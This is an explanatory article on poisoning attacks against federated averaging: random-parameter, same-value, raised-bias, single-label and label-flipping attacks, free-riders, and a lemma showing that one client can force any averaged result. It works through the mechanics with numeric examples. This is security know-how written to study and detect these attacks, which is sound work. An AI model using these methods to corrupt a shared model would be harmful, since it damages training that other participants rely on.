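# Random and constant-output poisoning attacks on federated learning, and why they are easy to detect

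## Federated averaging and the clients who can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a coordinating server. The server merges the results into a new shared model and sends that out for another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph makes excellent training data but much of it is too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's iOS 13 among the products that later used the method. Phone systems typically pick 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a million or more,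 and run for 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, there are usually 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

The arrangement keeps the data private, but the server has to average model updates from machines it does not control, and those updates may have nothing to do with the data they were supposedly trained on.

### One round

To the server, a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which together determine what the model answers to any input. Even the small network for reading handwritten digits that McMahan and colleagues used has 199,210 of them. A round of their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), goes like this:

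1. The server picks some of the available clients at random and sends them the current global model, w.
2. Each chosen client k starts from w and trains on its own nₖ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on that batch fastest, makes the change and moves on to the next batch, often for several passes over the data.
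3. Each client sends back the parameters it ended with, wₖ.
4. The server averages what it received, giving more weight to clients with more data. The result is the new global model, w′.

With m clients in the round and n = n₁ + … + nₘ examples among them, the fourth step is

w′ = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·wₘ

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not, in general, produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same w. There is no particular reason to expect a list of numbers that did not come from training w to average well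 with the others.

In many systems the client sends its update, the difference wₖ − w between its trained model and the global model it started from, instead of the trained model itself. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write FedAvg this way, with the server averaging the updates using the same weights and adding the result to the old global model. Both versions produce the same new global model, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the global model is (2, −1) and three clients train it.

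| Client | Examples | Weight | Model after training | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1/4 | (2.4, −1.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| B | 100 | 1/4 | (1.6, −0.8) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| C | 200 | 1/2 | (2.2, −1.4) | (0.2, −0.4) |

The weighted average of the models is (2.1, −1.2). The weighted average of the updates is (0.1, −0.2), and adding that to (2, −1) also gives (2.1, −1.2). The two results match for any number of parameters because the weights sum to one and every client started from the same model w, so subtracting w before averaging and adding it back doesn't change the result.

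The word "submission" covers whatever a client sends, whether an update or a model. The form matters when a client sends numbers without training. A client that sends (0, 0) as an update proposes no change to the global model and only dilutes the other clients' contributions. The same numbers sent as a model amount to an update of (−2, 1), five times as long as any honest update in the table.

### What the server can check

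The server has the global model it sent out and the submissions it received, and it can keep both from one round to the next. It may also have a validation set, a small collection of labelled examples from a public source or its own data, for testing submissions. Avent and colleagues point out that several defences need held-out data resembling the clients' data, and that a federated server may have none. Some systems limit the server further by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the submissions to it.

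The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot count a client's examples and has to take the nₖ in the formula on trust. It also cannot confirm that any training took place. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, say that in distributed training generally, the other machines cannot check whether a proposed update was computed correctly on real data. The server can only compare the numbers it receives with other numbers, or run the model they define and look at its outputs.

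### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

A poisoning attack interferes with a model during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides these attacks by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in data poisoning and the model's parameters in model poisoning. In federated learning, model poisoning means sending malicious local updates to the server. *FedGreed* (2025), a paper on a defence, tests one attack of each kind. In the first, clients swap the labels on their examples and then train as usual. In the second, they add random noise to their updates before sending them.

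Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since bad data can do harm only by changing what the client sends. They conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no formal proof. The intuition is that a data poisoner can send only the parameters that a few passes of gradient descent produce from the corrupted data, whereas a model poisoner can send any parameters, including ones that no plausible dataset would lead to in a single round. Random parameters are one example, and a client needs no data to produce them.

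Papers don't always follow these definitions. *FedGuard* (2025) does, describing model poisoning as changing the uploaded parameters without altering the underlying data. But the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) counts clients who alter their model's parameters as data poisoners, and *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa, 2023) uses "data injection" for attacks that send false parameters. Under the NIST definitions, both are model poisoning.

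Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an attacker gets an image classifier to label green cars as birds while it still recognises everything else. The difference matters for detection because a successful untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues say that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches such attacks, but the damage may be done by then, so it is better to stop them during training.

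An attack that makes the model give one fixed answer to every input is untargeted in the sense used for poisoning, even though the attacker has picked a particular class. A digit classifier that always answers 9 is right about one time in ten, which makes it useless. The literature on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a finished model) uses "targeted" differently, to mean aiming at a particular wrong class. Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between targeted and untargeted poisoning, and note that an attack aimed at a feature that every test example shares is in effect untargeted.

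### "Byzantine" clients

Much of this literature calls a misbehaving client Byzantine. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle in distributed computing in which commanders must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them send false messages. Blanchard and colleagues applied it to machine learning across many computers, using it to mean completely arbitrary behaviour by some of the machines. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) credits them with first pointing out that designers of federated systems should account for such clients.

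In Blanchard and colleagues' analysis, "arbitrary" includes the worst case, in which the Byzantine machines know the server's rule for combining submissions, know what every other machine has sent and can work together. A client that sends random numbers also counts as Byzantine, but it uses none of these powers. A proven guarantee against Byzantine clients therefore covers random submissions too, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But a defence tested only against random noise may fail against a Byzantine client that makes full use of what it knows.

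Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" only for untargeted poisoning, while *FedGuard* uses it for both data poisoning and model poisoning.

### How alike honest clients are

How much a bad submission stands out depends on how much the good ones vary, which depends largely on the clients' data. The data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples are in effect a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues point out that if the training examples are divided among the clients at random, then for any setting of the parameters, the error on one client's data equals, on average, the error on everyone's data. When this fails, the data are non-IID, and one client's error may be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the overall error.

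Data can be non-IID in several ways, which Avent and colleagues sort out:

- Clients may see different mixes of labels. Kangaroos turn up in Australia and in zoos.
- The inputs may differ although the labelling rule is the same, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- One label may look different from place to place. Parked cars in winter wear snow in some regions only.
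- The same input may deserve different labels, since people disagree about which sentences sound positive.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Real datasets probably mix all of these, but most experiments imitate only the first, by splitting an existing dataset according to its labels. Avent and colleagues say the assumption that data are IID "clearly almost never holds in practice", though it makes the mathematics much easier and gives a baseline.

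With IID data, honest clients start from the same model and learn from similar examples, so their updates point in roughly the same direction and an odd one is easy to pick out. With non-IID data, the honest updates spread apart. In the extreme case, a client has examples of only one class. Avent and colleagues observe, in a discussion of personalised models, that the most accurate model for that client's own data always predicts that class. An honest client like this therefore trains towards the same model that an attacker might send on purpose.

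### Crude attacks and broken clients

An attack is crude if the attacker builds the submission without regard to what honest clients send. Examples include drawing every parameter at random, setting every parameter to the same value, and sending a ready-made model that always gives the same answer. This definition doesn't depend on how much harm the attack does. Shalom and colleagues say that random parameters degrade the global model rapidly but are relatively easy to detect. Adding noise to an honest update, as in *FedGreed*, is a borderline case, and is crude if the attacker sets the amount of noise without considering how much honest updates vary.

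Avent and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see the honest updates can make its own hard to detect by giving them a similar size and variance. Chen and colleagues doubt that real attackers get to see those updates, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client to finish before starting, and might then miss the deadline for the round. The objection is reasonable, but a malicious client can still train honestly on its own data and use the result to estimate what the others will send. The attackers that Shalom and colleagues study disguise themselves in roughly this way, by mixing an honestly trained model with a false one.

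Crude attacks require much less of the attacker, and many systems have few defenses against them. Chen and colleagues surveyed fourteen federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, and the researchers found no security guarantee for eleven of them.

Crude submissions can also come from faulty clients, without any attacker. If a client's program fails to load its trained parameters and uploads freshly initialised ones instead, it sends random parameters. If a client's labelling code assigns the same class to every example, its model will be trained towards predicting that class for every input. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems they set aside, and Blanchard and colleagues name stalled processes and biased data samples as everyday causes of Byzantine behaviour. Avent and colleagues add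 preprocessing bugs, such as code that inverts the pixels of every image. The server cannot detect such a bug directly because it never sees the images. They judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks, but potentially more common.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, call a client "abnormal" whether the cause is malice or a defect in hardware or software. They give four reasons for detecting such clients: to limit the harm to the model, to report the client, to keep the model from clients who should not have it, and to avoid paying rewards for worthless work. At least the first two apply fully to an honest client with a bug. The server cannot tell from the submission alone whether the client is malicious or faulty, but it does not need to know during the current round, because it should leave the submission out in either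 case. The cause matters afterwards, when the server's operator has to decide whether to have the client repaired or shut it out.

Google's software handles extreme submissions as a maintenance problem. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator*, a ready-made function for combining submissions, replaces extremely large values with zeros, and its documentation gives the reason as "data corruption on clients".

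## Attacks that send random parameters

To send random parameters, a client needs to know little more than the number of parameters in the global model, because the server rejects submissions of the wrong size. The client can count the parameters in the copy it receives each round. The attacks differ in whether the random numbers represent a whole model or an update, how large they are, and whether the client draws new ones every round.

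### The variants

The simplest variant, which Shalom and colleagues call the randomized attack, replaces the whole model with random numbers. In *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 33 of 100 participants replaced their models with draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one, so the values are typically around one in size. The participants pass models around a ring without a server, but a client could send the same parameters to a server. These values are large for a neural network. The usual initialisation methods draw smaller weights for neurons with more inputs, and for a neuron that takes in the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the weights are typically a few hundredths. A faulty client may upload freshly initialised parameters, which are also random but of ordinary size.

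Other attackers replace the update. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) tested this in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* with 20 machines training a network together. Six of them sent Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 200) instead of their gradients, the directions of change computed from a batch of data. Xie and colleagues rank this "Gaussian attack" among the weaker ones because it uses no information from the other machines. Their "omniscient" attacker knows every honest gradient and sends their sum multiplied by a large negative number.

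A client can also train honestly and then add noise to the result, but this requires data and computing power. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) call this "random weights generation" in *DART*. They distinguish it from more sophisticated attacks that tune the distribution of the noise to avoid detection.

Finally, a client can draw one random model and send it every round. Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues did this in *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2022), initialising a network at random and injecting it at every step. In *MPAF* (2022), Cao and Gong used the same idea in an attack with fake clients, which an attacker can run in bulk on phone emulators. Each fake client sends the update λ(r − w), where w is the current global model, r is the fixed random model and λ is a multiplier. With λ = 1, this is the update the server would compute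 if the client had sent r as its model. The attacker sees only the global models and doesn't know the clients' data, the server's averaging rule or its learning rate. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes this as the simplest attack of its kind, requiring the least knowledge and ability.

### Free-riders

Some clients send random parameters without intending to harm the model. A free-rider skips the training and fakes its submission to receive the global model or a payment for taking part. According to *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019), clients do this mainly because they have no data they can or will use, or because they want to save computing power. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) adds that the global model may have high commercial value in fields such as medicine, where data are scarce.

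The easiest way for a free-rider to fake an update is to return the global model unchanged, but the server can spot this at once because the update is all zeros. Free-riders therefore send random numbers instead. In the "random weights attack" of Lin and colleagues, the client draws each entry of its update uniformly between −R and R, using past experience of training to choose an R that matches honest updates. In a test with 100 clients holding similar data, the fake update had a much smaller spread than the honest ones when R = 0.0001. When R = 0.001, their spreads were almost indistinguishable after round 10.

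The free-rider that Fraboni and colleagues tested measures how much the parameters changed between the first two global models it received, adds Gaussian noise of that size to the current global model, and reduces the noise in later rounds. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* calls free-riders without data or computing power "anonymous" and says that they typically send Gaussian noise. "Selfish" free-riders may build more elaborate fake updates, such as the difference between two earlier global models.

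A free-rider and a poisoner can therefore send the same kind of random noise, but usually at very different sizes. The free-rider wants a good final model, so it has a strong reason to keep the noise small.

### What each variant adds to the average

Let p be the attacker's share of the weight in the average, and let h be the weighted average of the models that the honest clients trained. If the attacker sends the model s, federated averaging gives

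w′ = (1 − p)·h + p·s

Let ε be a list of fresh random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A client that sends noise as its update effectively sends the model s = w + ε, and one that sends a random model sends s = ε. A client that adds noise to honest training sends its trained model plus ε, and one that repeats a random model sends s = r every time. In the first three cases, the average effect is the same as sending the model with ε set to zero.

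Suppose client A is the attacker in the previous section's example, where the global model has two parameters, (2, −1). Client A has a quarter of the weight, and B and C train as before.

| What A sends | What A needs | New global model, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest model | Data | (2.1, −1.2) |
| Its honest model plus noise | Data | (2.1, −1.2) |
| Noise as an update | Number of parameters | (2.0, −1.15) |
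| A new random model each round | Number of parameters | (1.5, −0.9) |
| The random model (−3, 4) every round | Number of parameters | (0.75, 0.1) |

On average, sending noise instead of an update has the same effect as sending zeros. It reduces the honest clients' progress to 1 − p times what it would otherwise be. The noise's only other effect is to add variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p²σ² to each parameter.

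That variance can still be ruinous. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, six of the 20 submissions were independent noise, which left an error with a standard deviation of about 24 in every entry of the averaged gradient. If all six machines had sent the same noise, the standard deviation would have been 60. Independent noises partly cancel out, because averaging q of them divides their variance by q.

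With small noise, by contrast, training with free-riders converges on average to the same model as training without them, as Fraboni and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the error near its minimum. When the honest clients together propose no further change, adding a submission that also proposes none on average leaves the model where it is. However, the final model varies more from run to run, and the extra variance grows with the share of the data that the free-riders claim to have.

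Their experiments support this. They trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare, with five honest clients and enough free-riders to make up about 15%, 50% or 90% of the participants. The final accuracy stayed within the range of 30 runs without free-riders. At 90%, however, training was so slow that the error on the training data didn't reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds. That fits the formula, which reduces the honest clients' progress to a tenth of its normal value. They suggest the accuracy held up because the model reaches that level early in training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* warns that free-riders' noise undermines accuracy. That is surely true of large noise, but in these tests the free-riders matched their noise to the size of real updates.

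### The shrinking effect of a random model

A random model with mean zero also pulls every parameter towards zero, because the average becomes (1 − p)·h plus noise, where p is the attacker's share of the weight and h is the honest clients' average. An attacker with a tenth of the weight multiplies the honest average by 0.9 and adds noise.

This may do less harm than expected. Many networks use ReLU, a rule that replaces a neuron's negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) shows that in a ReLU network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output scores by c to the power L. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so a network with smaller weights gives the same answers with less confidence. With five layers and a factor of 0.9, the scores fall to 59% of their original size. The result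 holds only for networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) and without batch normalisation (layers that rescale the values passing through), and many real networks have both.

*Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) reports that accuracy rose when the server shrank the average by multiplying it by 0.9 every round. When the clients had similar data, the accuracy of a small image classifier rose from 65.5% to 69.8%, and that of the larger AlexNet from 74.2% to 75.0%. An attacker with a tenth of the weight who sends random models therefore probably does most of the damage through the noise. With a much larger share, the shrinking could matter too, since the honest clients have to undo it every round.

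### Fresh noise and repeated models over many rounds

Noise drawn anew each round has no preferred direction, so the errors from different rounds partly cancel. If nothing else moved the parameters, 100 rounds of independent noise would typically shift each one 10 times as much as a single round, because the typical sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. A push of the same size in a constant direction would shift it 100 times as much.

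Honest training also removes some of the noise, since the clients start each round from the noisy model and correct part of the error. Sinha and colleagues analyze this effect for noise on the radio links between participants. Near the end of training, a model retains the noise of roughly its last 1/(2ηc) transfers, where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and c measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. They set c = 1 and lower the learning rate during training, so the formula gives about 17 transfers at the start and about 270 by round 500. Noise injected late in training should therefore take longer to fade.

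If an attacker sends the same random model r every round, its effect doesn't cancel out. The average can be written as w′ = h + p(r − h), so each round the server moves the honest average h a fraction p of the way towards r. If the honest clients stopped training, an attacker with 5% of the weight would cover half the distance in about 14 rounds and nearly all of it eventually. Tezuka and colleagues likewise note that all the models in their network would converge on the injected one if nobody trained. In practice the honest clients keep training, so the global model can settle somewhere between r and the model they would reach without the attacker.

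Cao and Gong compared the two approaches, multiplying both the fresh noise and the pull towards r by a million. With one fake client for every hundred real ones, either approach reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. The pull towards r did far more harm than fresh noise only when the server used an average designed to resist outliers. They suspect that its consistent direction explains the difference, which is plausible, but they did not test this explanation separately.

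### What a random network predicts

When an attack repeatedly sends the same random model, the global model moves towards it, so that model's predictions matter. An untrained network often gives nearly all the images in a set the same label instead of spreading them evenly over the classes.

*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2024) tested untrained two-layer image networks on the cat and dog pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One design used ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group. The other used average pooling and tanh, which maps values symmetrically into the range from −1 to 1. Over many random draws of the weights, the tanh networks most often split the pictures about evenly, while the ReLU networks most often put nearly all of them in one class, which depended on the draw.

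A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the highest output. In a random network, each output varies from image to image around its own average, which depends on the random weights. When these averages are far apart compared with the variation between images, the network predicts the same class for almost every image.

These offsets arise because ReLU never outputs a negative value, so each neuron's average output over all the images is above zero. The next layer multiplies these averages by random weights and adds them up, giving a sum that is the same for every image but differs between outputs. With tanh and inputs centred on zero, the averages are zero, so the sum is also zero. Francazi and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, the bias appears exactly when the averages differ from zero.

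They measure the bias by a ratio, γ, which is the variance of the centres across random draws divided by the variance of an output across images. For two classes and very wide layers, their equations imply that the share of images in the first class is

G = Φ(√γ · Z)

where Z is a single standard normal draw for each network and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. When γ is close to zero, every network splits the images evenly, and when γ = 1, every split is equally likely. At γ = 10, about 69% of random networks put more than nine tenths of the images in one class. A single ReLU layer gives a γ of only about 0.47, for which the figure is about 6%, so strongly lopsided networks need something more. Max pooling over large groups, inputs far from zero, and many ReLU layers can each raise γ without limit.

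Even a very simple network with random weights can put most inputs in one class. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied a single neuron with n binary inputs and no bias term. They proved that with random weights, the number of input combinations it places in class 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven inputs there are 128 combinations, and the neuron puts all of them in class 0 with probability 1/128. If an independent coin flip decided the class of each combination, that probability would be 1/2¹²⁸. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens the tendency towards a constant answer, at least for very wide layers.

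The effect also appears in a large network with ten classes. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with standard initialisation and no training. The network gave one class an average probability close to 1 and the others close to 0.

Not every design behaves like this. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them, and *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the position of these layers makes a large difference. Networks with normalisation after the ReLU step consistently split their predictions evenly between classes, while those with it before, as is common, often favoured one class. The attacker cannot change the position, because the global model fixes the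 design.

When the network's design makes a random model favour one class, a client that sends the same random model every round is in effect mounting a constant-output attack with a randomly chosen class. An attacker who wants a particular class can keep drawing random models until one favours it. With ten classes, this takes about ten tries and a handful of unlabelled images to check which class each model favours. A client that draws a new model each round has no steady effect, because the favoured class changes between draws.

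## Attacks that send a model with one fixed answer

A client that keeps sending the same random model may push the global model towards a single class, but chance decides which one. In the constant-output attack, as Shalom and colleagues define it, the attacker deliberately steers the global model towards assigning every input to a chosen class c. In their example, the attacker wants a digit classifier to label every image as 9. The attacker trains a false model that does this in advance, then pulls the global model towards it.

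A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class, and the model answers with the class that scores highest. The score of class k is

sₖ = vₖ·x + bₖ

Here x is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input, and vₖ·x is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the class's weight for it. The bias bₖ is the same for every input. The model gives one fixed answer when the same class scores highest for every input. A client can cause this by training on a single label, by raising one bias, or by giving every parameter the same value.

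### Training on a single label

The client labels all its examples c and trains as usual. It doesn't need the true labels, so any images of the right size will do. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, a training step changes each class's bias in proportion to the share of examples with that label minus the model's average predicted probability for that class. The share is one for c and zero for every other class, so the bias of c rises and the others fall. The weights in every layer also change in ways that make c more likely. As the probability of c approaches one, the steps shrink because hardly any error is left.

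Under the NIST definitions, an attack in which the client corrupts only its labels is data poisoning, while raising a bias or sending identical values is model poisoning.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) tested an attack in which 30% of the clients were malicious and trained with all their labels set to 0. With 100 clients sharing MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the averaged model got 90.20% of the test images wrong in all ten runs. A model that always answers 0 has exactly this error, because 980 of the 10,000 test images are zeros, so the attack had evidently produced a constant model. Large random updates seem to have done the same on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The error there was exactly 90.00% in every run, which is what a constant model would get, since each of the ten classes makes up a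 tenth of the test set.

With ten clients, three of them malicious, single-label training raised the error on MNIST only from 2.56% to 8.48%. The paper doesn't explain why the model collapsed in the large federation but not in this small one. Both had the same share of malicious clients, and in both about seven in ten images of a 3 had the correct label, so a model fitted to all the clients' data together should still classify these images as 3s. The collapse therefore probably depends on how the training proceeds. One difference is that each client had 5,000 images in the small federation and only 500 in the large one.

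### Raising one bias

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds. A client adds 10 to the bias of the bird class and changes nothing else.

| Photograph | Cat score | Dog score | Bird score | Bird score with 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| Dog | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Bird | −1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Before the change the model is right every time, and afterwards it always answers "bird". It still extracts the same features and computes the same cat and dog scores, but the bird score is now always higher. The bird score was originally at most 6 below the highest score, in the cat photograph, so adding anything above 6 to its bias makes the model answer "bird" for all three photographs. Averaging shrinks the change, so a client with a tenth of the weight has to add more than 60 if no other client changes that bias.

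The method comes from research on fault injection, in which an attacker alters a trained model's parameters in the hardware that runs it, for example with a laser. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a "single bias attack" that raises the last-layer bias of the attacker's chosen class. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), this attack changes one parameter, while a related attack that uses gradient descent to choose new weights changes about a thousand. The evidence for both came from simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The overview adds that an attacker can also use a bias in an earlier layer, but only in a ReLU network and only if the change is severe. A malicious client in federated learning can change the bias directly, because it writes the parameters it sends.

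### Giving every parameter the same value

In the same-value attack, every number the attacker submits is the same constant. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) sets it to 100, and *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives 100, 200 and 300 as typical choices. Ordinary weights are thousands of times smaller.

A model whose parameters are all equal cannot distinguish between classes because it gives them all the same score. If the features of a photograph are (2, 0, 1) and every weight and bias is 100, the cat score is 100·2 + 100·0 + 100·1 + 100 = 400. The dog and bird scores are calculated the same way, so they are also 400. Another photograph may give a score of 700, but all three classes still get the same score, and therefore a probability of one third each. Software commonly breaks such ties by choosing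 the first class on its list, so if cat is listed first, the answer is always "cat".

However, the global model is an average, so its parameters aren't all identical unless the attacker has all the weight in that average. An attacker with a tenth of the weight who sends 100 for every parameter multiplies the honest clients' average by 0.9 and adds 10 to each parameter. The harm from the added constant depends on the network's depth.

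Li and colleagues used softmax regression, which has only the last layer, so its features are the pixels themselves. Plain averaging still worked when four or eight of 20 machines sent 100 in every entry of their gradients. The paper attributes this to the "special structure" of softmax regression. Adding a constant d to every weight and bias raises every class's score by the same amount, d times (the sum of the pixels plus one), so the predicted class stays the same.

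A hidden layer removes this protection. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and pixel values that are never negative, a large positive d gives every hidden neuron the same large boost. The boost is much larger than the neurons' learned responses, so they all output nearly the same number. Each class's score is then roughly that number times the sum of the class's last-layer weights, plus an amount that all classes share, so the model predicts the class with the largest sum for almost every image. If d is large and negative, every hidden neuron outputs zero and the model always predicts the class with the highest bias. In both cases the honest clients' parameters determine which class the model predicts, so an attacker who wants a particular class has to use one of the other methods.

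### How much of the model changes

The network in Shalom and colleagues' experiments has 1,199,882 parameters in four layers, going by the layer sizes they list. The three methods alter very different amounts of the network.

| | Single-label training | Raised bias | Same-value attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Inputs and computing power | The current global model | The number of parameters |
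| Parameters changed | Most, each by a little | One | All, mostly by a lot |
| Who determines the class | The attacker | The attacker | The honest clients' parameters |

Altering a few weights can have nearly the same effect as raising a bias. *DeepHammer* (2020), a study of attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory, tested ResNet-20, an image classifier with roughly 270,000 parameters. Flipping 18 bits in its weights made it assign 99.63% of the CIFAR-10 test images to one chosen class. Even when the researchers picked no class and searched only for the most damaging flips, the model assigned nearly all inputs to a single class. They suggest that the search mostly amplifies weights with strong links to one output. Constant output is therefore a common way for a classifier to fail, as well as something an attacker may aim for.

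### A fixed destination

A constant-output attacker can send the same false model in every round. The effects of successive rounds then add up, as they do when an attacker repeats one random model, whereas the effects of fresh random parameters partly cancel out. The attacker can also introduce the false model gradually. Shalom and colleagues' attacker sends a mixture of g parts honest model and 1 − g parts false model, and lowers g from one towards zero. They set g = 1/√(t + 1) in round t, so the submission is entirely honest in round 0, half false in round 3 and nine tenths false in round 99.

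The idea is older than this attack. In *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation*, Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz (2013) studied networks whose members repeatedly average their values with their neighbours'. A "stubborn" member that never changes its value can pull the others arbitrarily far from the correct average. In *Data Injection Attack on Decentralized Optimization*, Wu, Wai and colleagues extended the question to networks that jointly solve an optimisation problem, and found that coordinated insiders could steer the final state "to a point of their choosing".

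Unlike the members of a plain averaging network, honest clients in federated learning keep training, which corrects the model but can do so slowly. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a bias is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the bias by at most 0.1. Reversing a rise of 10 through the bias alone would take at least 100 steps, but the other weights also adjust, which shortens the recovery. In Shalom and colleagues' experiment, the attack succeeded even against 19 honest clients.

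Several attackers strengthen each other's effect only if they agree on the same fixed answer, which is why Shalom and colleagues treat them as a single attacker. In the example with the three photographs, suppose one attacker's submission raises the dog bias in the global model by 10 and another's raises the bird bias by 10. The model stops answering "cat", but it still distinguishes the dog from the bird because both scores have risen by the same amount.

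### Label flipping

In a label-flipping attack, as Shalom and colleagues use the term, the attacker picks a permutation of the labels and either trains on data relabeled that way or sends a model that has already learned the permutation. In their example, every digit is relabeled as a different one, so 0 becomes 3, 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 7, and so on. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) simply reverses the list of classes, so with ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Muñoz-González and colleagues apply the name "label flipping" to clients with all labels set to 0, but this is a constant-output attack because it merges the classes instead of permuting them.

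A model that has perfectly learned Shalom and colleagues' permutation gets every digit wrong, so it is less accurate than a model that always answers 9. But the first model still separates the ten digits, so anyone who knows the permutation can translate its answers back and get a perfect classifier. The constant model's answers can't be translated back because they carry no information about the image.

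A flipped model is harder to detect than a constant one because it can look much like an honest model. An attacker can make one without training by taking an accurate model and moving each class's last-layer weights and bias to another class's place. In Shalom and colleagues' network, this rearranges 1,290 parameters without changing their values or the other layers. The flipped model's answers also spread over the classes, so the server generally needs correctly labelled examples to see that they are wrong. With a constant model, a varied set of unlabelled images is enough to arouse suspicion.

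Shalom and colleagues call label flipping "more challenging to detect" than the constant-output attack, but their experiments measure the global model's error, not how often the server identifies the attacker. One possible reason for the difficulty, given in *AntiFLipper* (2025), a paper on a defence against label flipping, is that flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size. That defence still caught every attacker and flagged no honest client on CIFAR-10, with moderately uneven data and 40% of the clients flipping all their labels.

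Some constant-output attacks are less conspicuous than others, because ordinary training on a single label can produce updates of ordinary size. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a rule that averages only the updates closest to others, on MNIST with three malicious clients out of ten. The error was 4.01% when those clients sent large random updates and 78.98% when they trained with every label set to 0. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, the error stayed below 5% under both attacks.

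## What plain averaging does with a bad submission

Federated averaging fixes each client's weight in the average but does not limit the numbers a client may send. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious client can therefore fully determine the result.

### One client can force any result

Their lemma covers every rule that computes

λ₁·s₁ + λ₂·s₂ + … + λₘ·sₘ

where s₁ to sₘ are the submissions and λ₁ to λₘ are weights that the server has fixed in advance, none of them zero. Suppose client m knows what the others have sent and wants the result to be some list of numbers U. It sends

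sₘ = (U − λ₁·s₁ − … − λₘ₋₁·sₘ₋₁) / λₘ

The server multiplies this by λₘ, which cancels the division. It then adds the other clients' terms, which cancel the subtracted ones and leave U. The algebra applies to each parameter separately, so a large model is no safer than a small one.

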